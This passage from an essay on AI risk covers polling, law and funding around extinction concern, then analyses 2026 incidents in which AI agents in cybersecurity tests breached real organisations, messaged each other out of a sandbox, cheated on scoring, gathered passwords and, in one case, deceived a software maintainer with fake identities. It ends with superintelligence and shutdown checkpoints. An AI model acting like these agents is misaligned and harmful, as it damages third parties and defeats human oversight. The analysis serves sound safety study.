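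Polling by political group also counts against a simple trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about other harms. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI (40% against 24%) and of growing economic inequality (66% against 36%). If fear of extinction drove out other fears, Democrats should have been less worried than Republicans about inequality. These are averages for whole parties, though, and an analysis of individual answers would be more convincing.

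### Press coverage and the Coxon episode

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 put extinction in the news more suddenly than anything since 2023. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the thread drew tens of millions of views, and Anthropic's head of alignment work replied that Coxon was correct. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a worldwide reaction within days, with the leaders of rival laboratories agreeing that development should slow down.

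Narayanan and Kapoor see the episode as a case of extinction getting more attention than better-grounded dangers. They say the hacks that AI agents had carried out that summer produced only a few headlines, orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon's resignation did. They think this is easy to explain, because hacks are in the news every day and these ones did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the prospect of everyone dying is visceral.

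Their comparison is an impression, not a count of articles, though the difference was probably large. It shows that extinction attracts more coverage than hacking, but not that it takes coverage away from hacking. The hacks had already failed to become a big story before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have been the reason. Afterwards he helped to publicise them, so people who came for the extinction story also heard about a present danger. He told interviewers that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems "entirely of their own accord", and called such attacks warning shots. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure.

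That is one case, and hacking by AI agents is the present danger most like those in extinction scenarios, so people campaigning against biased hiring software shouldn't expect the same benefit. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often includes existential themes. To find out whether extinction stories displace others, researchers would have to classify all AI coverage by subject, week by week, and check whether stories about bias, surveillance and job loss became rarer when extinction stories became common.

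The polls taken after Coxon's resignation at least show which fears were strongest once the extinction story had spread. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction came last of the risks reported, at 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

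Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in its headline that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. This is compatible with the 33%, because saying one is concerned about something is much easier than calling it a high risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, drew the same contrast as CBS, saying that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. An earlier YouGov survey about technology in general had a similar result, with 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

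So extinction had not displaced present harms in people's minds. It is less clear how much the episode changed their views. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll on 18 to 21 September. But in December 2025, 77% of respondents to a YouGov poll were already concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity. The available polls come from different pollsters and asked different questions, so subtracting one figure from another would not show the effect of Coxon's warning.

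Concern is also a poor guide to what people want politicians to spend time on. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that concern about AI is high but its salience is very low. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans call AI, or the advance of computers generally, the country's most important problem. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote a month before the midterm elections. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and 40 points behind the economy. In an Associated Press and NORC poll, covered in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be among Congress's highest priorities, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living.

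This makes the zero-sum picture less plausible for voters. If AI as a whole gets so little public attention, concern about extinction can grow far more by displacing other subjects than by displacing algorithmic bias. The limited politics around AI also remains local and material. In March 2026 an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) expected it to focus on data centres and protection for workers. After Coxon's warning, 61% of voters told Pew Research Center that they disliked leaders who support data centres near them. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

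### Law

Concern about extinction is most likely to displace other subjects in a legislature, because legislators have limited time. Public opinion may also matter least there. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a movement that long put more weight on closed-door meetings, dense blog posts and money than on persuading the public. Any displacement may therefore happen in a minister's office, where an experiment with headlines would not detect it.

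The evidence from the first months after the 2023 warnings was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had complained that month that playing up hypothetical existential harms diverts legislative attention, but she welcomed the order as quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and Congress passed very few of them.

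The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, fits the distraction argument better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that they did not mean to minimise those harms, and that existing national and international processes could deal with them better. That is a fair reason for an international meeting to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but only if the other processes actually address those harms.

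Later summits moved away from extreme risks. The 2024 meeting in Seoul added innovation and inclusion to safety. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in India the AI Impact Summit. If concern about extinction had been taking attention from present harms, those harms should have gained the most attention when that concern receded. They did gain some, but so did investment and adoption. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety. Campaigners against biased algorithms and campaigners against superintelligence were both losing out to economic growth.

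California provides a closer comparison. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings or to make critical decisions. His objection is close to what critics of extinction talk say, and he had the final decision, but legislators had already spent part of their session on the bill.

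US states have passed more laws on present harms from AI than on catastrophic risk. EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a press release and so a weak source, reports that more than 1,000 AI bills were introduced in the states in 2025 and that 30 states have passed laws on election deepfakes. California did not enact a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models until 2025, and New York followed. These totals make it unlikely that concern about extinction has kept state legislatures from working on other AI issues. However, the bill count isn't divided by subject, and one contested bill can take more of a committee's time than twenty uncontroversial ones.

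The European Union's AI Act looks at first like a better example of displacement. Its rules on high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, which are the main concerns of people who make the distraction argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include assessing systemic risks that are more speculative, had already begun to apply on schedule in August 2025.

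The documented causes have little to do with extinction. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, and it made the proposal as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it in 2025 after similar complaints from business.

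Concern about extinction could still have contributed to the delay indirectly. Commission staff spent much of 2024 and 2025 on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which may have delayed guidance on high-risk systems if the same people would otherwise have been writing it. This could explain only part of the delay, because separate standards bodies were responsible for the missing standards. Staff records could show whether it happened.

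Public opinion does not seem to be holding back rules on ordinary uses of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. People chose rules that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, and the preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky. If alarm about AI drew people away from regulating its everyday uses, the preference should have been weaker in that group. However, the survey asked about risk in general, not extinction, and the correlation doesn't show that frightening people would make them want stricter rules.

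### Money and research

Philanthropic money is the easiest resource for funders to move, so any displacement should be clearest there. The available figures don't show a fall in funding for work on present harms, at least in the first months after the 2023 warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its previous grant in 2021. It also gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms, without saying over how long.

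Jacob Haimes estimated that AI safety funding was about $180 million in 2024 alone. Work on present harms may well receive less philanthropic money, depending on how the ten foundations spread theirs. But that gap wouldn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms. Much of the safety money would probably have otherwise gone to causes outside AI, such as global health, whereas the Ford Foundation has long funded work on civil rights. One field can displace the other's funding only if they share at least some funders, so a sensible study would start with those funders.

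The comparison also depends on which spending is counted. When a bank checks its lending model for bias or a platform removes deepfakes, it is spending money on present harms, but that money doesn't appear in a list of charitable grants. The $180 million also excludes companies' spending on research into controlling their own models.

Governments provide the clearest case of one budget covering both concerns. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the best evidence for the distraction argument, because an official body dropped a present harm to concentrate on graver dangers. But the new priorities include fraud and child sexual abuse, which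 are also present harms, and the government had other reasons to stop talking about bias, since it wanted to please Washington and attract AI companies.

Less is known about research effort, beyond Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's finding that few academic papers on AI safety deal explicitly with extinction. Counting papers in each field over time would show which was growing faster, but not whether concern about extinction had drawn people away from work on fairness. Someone who studies how to detect deception in language models might otherwise have worked on making them faster. Finding out would require following individual careers, or comparing the subjects new doctoral students chose before and after 2023.

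The claim that extinction talk attracts investment has a problem with timing. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the one-sentence statement and soon after ChatGPT had shown that ordinary people would use such a product. Investors could see that demand and expect a return without believing in superintelligence. Talk of a godlike technology may have added something, but showing this would require finding investment that ChatGPT's success doesn't explain.

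The claim is more convincing about the people who founded and run the companies. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race to get there first, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". If he is right, fear of extinction helped to put another well-funded competitor into the race. Transformer says that early safety advocates kept quiet partly because they feared setting off a race to superintelligence, and that this fear was not paranoid in hindsight. The extinction warning would then have caused serious harm, strangely through people who believed it. But that harm concerns competition between AI companies. It would reduce the attention, money or law devoted to present harms only if the race also made companies careless about them, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

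### What the companies lobbied for

Coxon's resignation revived the charge of regulatory capture. According to Hindustan Times, AI enthusiasts saw it as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he said. Some of the groups that amplified it have funders connected to effective altruism. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Coxon about extinction, think the response was so unanimous that it looked coordinated, but they doubt that it was.

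The lobbying record doesn't support the charge against the industry as a whole. SB 1047 would have set strict rules on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI. But OpenAI had already argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, and in 2025 it asked the White House to protect companies from the growing number of state laws. This record fits the complaint in Swoboda and colleagues' first premise, that executives talk about extinction while seeking lighter regulation, better than David Sacks's complaint that they talk about it to get more of it.

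Sacks accused Anthropic, whose record is different. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after the legislature made some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed California's narrower replacement, a few weeks before Sacks made his accusation. A company that asks to be regulated may still hope to gain from it, and Anthropic's customers place some value on its reputation for caution.

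But California's 2025 law doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on start-ups. A firm trying to shut out newcomers would want those duties to fall on start-ups. Sacks could reply that a small first law makes larger ones easier to pass, or that strict rules on model releases would hurt companies that publish their models openly. Both replies are predictions about laws that California had not passed, and the evidence for them would be Anthropic's position on each later proposal.

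The industry has since spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation. According to EIN Presswire, a June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan drew roughly $60 million from groups for and against AI regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that favours regulation. If the companies had agreed to use fear of extinction to capture their regulators, they would have little reason to fund opposing campaigns.

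After Coxon's warning, Trump called such warnings a hoax, met technology leaders in September, and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This supports one part of the distraction argument, since alarm about extinction was followed by a White House meeting with executives and no new law. But the alarm probably didn't cause that outcome. Trump had favoured light regulation long before September, and he is unlikely to have passed a strict law against biased hiring software even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

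### Evidence that could settle the matter

Nearly every case lacks a measure of what would have happened otherwise. A sudden rise in extinction coverage makes this easier to estimate, because budgets and agendas from just before it show what institutions were already planning. Coxon's resignation is a good event to study. Researchers could count the committee hearings, floor time, agency staff hours and foundation grants devoted to bias, surveillance, fraud and job loss for a year on either side of September 2026.

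A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because the resignation came two months before a midterm election that will change who sets the agenda in Congress, and a recession or a scandal could also shift attention. A better study would compare states where local news covered the extinction story heavily with states where it got only brief coverage. It could also track subjects that compete for the same committees' time but have no connection with AI, such as online privacy or broadband. If hearings on AI bias fell where extinction coverage was heaviest, and hearings on broadband did not, that would be good evidence that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms from AI in particular. If both fell, it would be drawing attention from other subjects more generally. If hearings on AI bias rose most where coverage was heaviest, that would be the first real support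 from legislatures for Häggström's suggestion that alarm about one kind of AI risk increases concern about the other.

Grant budgets would take longer to show an effect, since foundations often set them a year or more ahead. Interviews could supply some of the missing evidence. A legislator's aide can say which bill the office set aside for another, and a programme officer can say which proposals lost out. Their memories would be imperfect and their motives mixed, but they would be describing actual choices between extinction and present harms, which ratings on a ten-point scale don't record.

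## Were the AI agent incidents of 2026 failures of people or of models?

Supporters of the human frailty argument claim that AI can threaten humanity only where people fail. Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed smaller-scale failures that are reasonable test cases for this claim. In each, AI agents taking part in cybersecurity tests attacked the computers or software of people outside the test.

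People quickly explained the incidents in two opposite ways. Jacob Coxon said that OpenAI's agents had acted "entirely of their own accord", whereas the two essayists in the Breakthrough Journal saw little evidence that the agents had any volition. Two narrower questions are easier to answer: whether an incident would have happened if competent people had set up the test, and whether it would have happened with a model that kept to its instructions. The answer to both can be no, which would mean that the incident required both a human failing and misconduct by the model.

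"Competent" here means as careful as people could have been with what was known at the time. When investigators say an agent knew or believed something, they rely on its written reasoning, the notes a model produces before it acts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI intended it to work alone, without the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third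 for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and took passwords, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits to several human failings. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The company had switched off safeguards that its public products have, partly on purpose, to measure the models' full abilities. It had software to monitor agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that after an alert on 27 June, the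 staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test then running.

Two of OpenAI's estimates suggest that a better set-up would have prevented the attack. In later tests, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

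Both estimates date from after the attack, when OpenAI knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might have achieved little, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries, but a single agent started the main message board. OpenAI also says it had tested the barrier around the agents, which they got through using previously unknown flaws. A competent team would therefore probably have prevented the attack, but only if it had monitored the agents as well as confining them.

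It is much clearer that the attack required misconduct by the models. Agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found many cases in which an agent noted that hacking Hugging Face was not part of its task, and none in which an agent concluded that it was. One agent wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds, but none alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

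The agents were trying to complete a task, but many also recorded that their method was off limits. This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task".

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they appeared to have found it in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

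There are reasons to be cautious about blaming the models. OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some settings, so they may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. One agent stopped because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

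### The breaches at Irregular

Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests run with Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company. The agents did not have to break out of anything, because the test computers had internet access by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, one of the company's Claude models gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look.

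Three Claude models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

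Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

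Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is right about how they began, since a properly closed network would have prevented all six runs, but less convincing about how they continued. An obedient model might well have entered the first company's system by mistake, as the research model entered another, but it should have stopped once it recognised the mistake. Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because it had been told that nothing was real and reasoned badly about evidence to the contrary. A model can follow its instructions and still do damage if it misunderstands its situation. Anthropic says that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, how far it went fell short of ideal behaviour, and plans more training in this area.

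Much less is public about the other two companies. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, in one case by guessing a password. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's claim that the model did no harm, was not misaligned and stopped each time it realised the company was real. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said that Gemini had believed the sites were part of the test. If it did believe this, an obedient model could have done the same. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, therefore attributes the incident to human error.

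Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source as saying that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems. These reports establish the human error, but not what the model had been told or whether it recognised what it was doing.

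Developers have an incentive to blame human error, because a contractor can correct a network setting in an afternoon, while a defect in a model may affect every customer. Google's account may be accurate, but outsiders have only Google's word for what Gemini believed. Anthropic at least promised to publish one transcript and was arranging for METR to see them all. OpenAI's admission that its models were misaligned is more credible than Google's denial, because an admission does more damage to the company making it.

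### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) intended its agents to have internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

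Human choices contributed to all this. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, had nobody watching the runs live, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But AISI says this does "not fully explain" the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

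The results also varied by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. If the set-up alone were to blame, the models should have behaved more alike. But the comparison is imperfect because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them, and the five models with no violations may have been less capable.

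Whether AISI's set-up was incompetent is a matter of judgement. Such tests commonly ran with open internet access and disabled filters, which had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models. AISI concedes that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough. A more cautious institute would have restricted access, but that would have been stricter than common practice in the field.

It is also unclear what following their instructions would have meant for these agents. Nobody had forbidden them to deceive strangers, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. The term fits the incident, although AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with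 real people.

### How the cases compare

| Incident | Would it have happened with a competent set-up? | Would it have happened with a model that kept to its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No | The first entry perhaps, the continued attack no |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No | **Undecided:** the model misjudged whether its surroundings were real |
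| Anthropic, research model | No | Probably, up to the point where it stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | No | **Undecided:** nothing public on its instructions or reasoning |
| Google, Gemini | No | Probably, if Google's account is right |
| AISI, mostly Mythos 5 | **Undecided:** the set-up was common practice | **Undecided:** no rule forbade the worst actions |

People who blame configuration and security have the stronger argument about the Irregular cases. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also traces Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured test environments. The Hugging Face case gives more support to people who stress the models' choices. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction between companies that left a connection open by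 mistake and one whose agent found its own way out.

Coxon and the Breakthrough Journal essayists were each partly right about OpenAI's agents. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they acted of their own accord in the sense that matters to the victim. But they were trying throughout to pass the test OpenAI had set, and nothing in either report suggests that they had a goal of their own.

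However, the sample is biased towards the frailty argument. All these incidents happened in tests where people had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do, so human decisions were bound to be among the causes.

### What follows if both causes were necessary

The incidents fit the frailty argument's first premise fairly well. In all but the AISI case, a competent set-up would certainly or probably have prevented what happened. If that pattern holds for larger disasters, human frailty will contribute to those too.

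The incidents don't support the frailty argument's conclusion that society need not spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The Hugging Face attack required both a faulty set-up and models that would overstep their limits. A supporter of the argument could say that fixing the set-up would have been enough, so work on the models is unnecessary. But fixing the models would also have been enough, and by the same reasoning work on set-ups would be unnecessary, so the attack doesn't justify neglecting either.

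Which cause to address first depends on how easily and reliably people can remove each one. Suppose that one test in 50 has a serious fault, and that agents overstep in one in 20 of the faulty tests. One test in 1,000 then ends in an incident. Halving either rate halves the risk, so the need for both causes to be present is no reason to start with one rather than the other.

The two causes may not stay equally easy to remove. The agents at Irregular needed an open connection, while OpenAI's agents faced a closed one and made their own opening. As models get better at finding flaws, smaller human mistakes will be enough to let them out, and eventually even a set-up that meets the best standards of its day may not contain them. An escape would then no longer require human frailty, except in the trivial sense in which it contributes to every disaster. AISI may already have come close to that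 point by following a practice that had been reasonable a year or two earlier.

OpenAI's planned repairs also show that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Some are ordinary security measures, such as stronger isolation and quicker escalation of alerts. Others involve training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. Those are alignment research problems, and OpenAI had known for about a decade about the underlying one, that models learn to cheat for rewards. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. Even if that counts as a human failing, correcting it requires misalignment research, which would be a low priority under the frailty argument.

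None of this shows that a takeover is likely. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and their efforts to evade security software were mostly short-sighted. Still, OpenAI says that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this sort of behaviour, which here arose from the ordinary goal of passing a test.

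Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something about the scoring. These agents were less attached to their own survival than a casual reading of the thesis would suggest, but their behaviour is consistent with Bostrom, who treats continued operation only as a means to a goal. It also gives little reason to hope that a threat of shutdown will keep a group of agents in line.

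### Is misuse the more pressing danger?

Many who make the frailty argument would reply that accidents in a test matter less than what criminals and hostile governments do with AI on purpose. California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* gives two examples. Anthropic said in November 2025 that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its technology to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. In 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a software flaw and turn it into a weapon, a case Google's John Hultquist called "the tip of the iceberg".

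Misuse of AI for hacking is probably doing more harm than accidents at present, although nobody has the figures to prove it. The accidents put agents inside the systems of at least eight organisations, while the espionage campaign reached only "a few". But this count probably misses more espionage than accidents, because Anthropic searched its own records for accidents after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas spies hide their work and their victims often keep quiet. Spies also use what they steal, while the agents at Irregular were only working to complete an exercise, and most of the damage ended when it did.

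Misuse by definition requires a malicious person, so these cases can't show whether AI is dangerous without human frailty. Misuse also requires a model that helps. A model that reliably refused would have denied the spies this tool, so work on models' conduct also helps against misuse.

Some precautions, however, work against only one of the dangers. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because it was "strikingly capable" at hacking. This restriction keeps the model from criminals but does nothing to prevent accidents inside a developer's own laboratory or at a trusted tester, where every incident in the table began.

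Biological weapons are the usual fear about extinction-scale misuse of AI, but the best experiment found no benefit from AI. In a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biological procedures, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

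Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 or 8 percentage points, so AI could still have doubled the completion rate. The result is good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about trained scientists, whom a government or a well-funded group could hire.

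The models in the trial also dated from the middle of 2025, so they were more than a year old by October 2026 and much older than the agents in the hacking incidents. Comparing the trial with those incidents therefore doesn't show that misalignment has overtaken misuse, because the evidence on misuse comes from older models than the evidence on misalignment. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models, and preferably with some experienced participants, before it could support a claim about which danger is more pressing now.

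### Data that would separate the two readings

Unlike the incident reports, the trial has random assignment. A developer could run the same exercise many times in a securely isolated copy of the internet, varying the human fault and the model independently. Some runs would have an impossible task and others a solvable one, and some would include an explicit ban on touching outside systems. The failure would lie mostly with the people who had not thought to write a clear ban if adding one stopped nearly all the violations, and mostly with the models if violations continued at a similar rate.

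Reports of real incidents would be more useful if they included the near misses. Anthropic disclosed how many runs it had reviewed, but not in how many of them the model reached a real system and then stopped without doing anything. If the model had carried on in six runs, those six would look like exceptions out of 100 that reached a real system, but like its normal behaviour out of seven.

Outsiders would need access to check any of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not do either with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the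 scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training.

The months after the repairs will provide another test if developers keep reporting incidents. If the incidents were mainly configuration failures, they should become rare once companies have closed the open connections and started monitoring, even as the models improve. If they were mainly failures of the models, new incidents should keep appearing through routes that nobody had thought to close, and more often with the models that are best at finding such routes.

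## Could people stop a system more capable than they are?

People could still switch off the agents in the 2026 incidents. The checkpoints argument must also hold for a system that plans and persuades better than its overseers. Four of the five checkpoints (resources, automation, weapons and shutdown) would come after such a system exists, and Swoboda and colleagues think people who rely on them underestimate what it could do.

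### What follows from the definition

Their case relies on Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence, from which they infer that such a system would probably get past all four checkpoints. A sceptic can object that this assumes the answer. If a superintelligence can by definition overcome any obstacle, no checkpoint could stop it, but only because of how the word is defined.

The objection is partly right. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how its cognitive performance compares with that of humans, not by whether it wins. A chess grandmaster is far better than a club player, but will still lose if they start without their queen and both rooks. Whether a superintelligence could get past a checkpoint likewise depends on how large its advantage and handicap are. Swoboda and colleagues say only that it is "likely" to find a way, so they don't treat its success as true by definition,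 but they describe its advantage at length and barely consider its handicap.

Greater intelligence may help an AI get round a password or a suspicious official, but it does much less to change the number of warheads or the time it takes to build a power station. *AI Survival Stories* mentions Bostrom's example of a being that has ordinary human thoughts but computes a trillion times faster. It could do a year's thinking in about 30 millionths of a second, but would still have to wait years for a power station to be built. However, sceptics assume their conclusion if they consider only the methods people have already thought of, since a superintelligence would be good at inventing new ones.

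If the "extremely powerful" AI in *AI Survival Stories* has to be unstoppable, people who warn about it can more easily argue that it would destroy humanity, but they will find it harder to argue that it will ever exist, because developers are less likely to build an unstoppable system than one that is merely cleverer than people. It would be fairer to fix a level of ability and ask how far a system with that ability would get at each checkpoint.

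### Dependence on human labour

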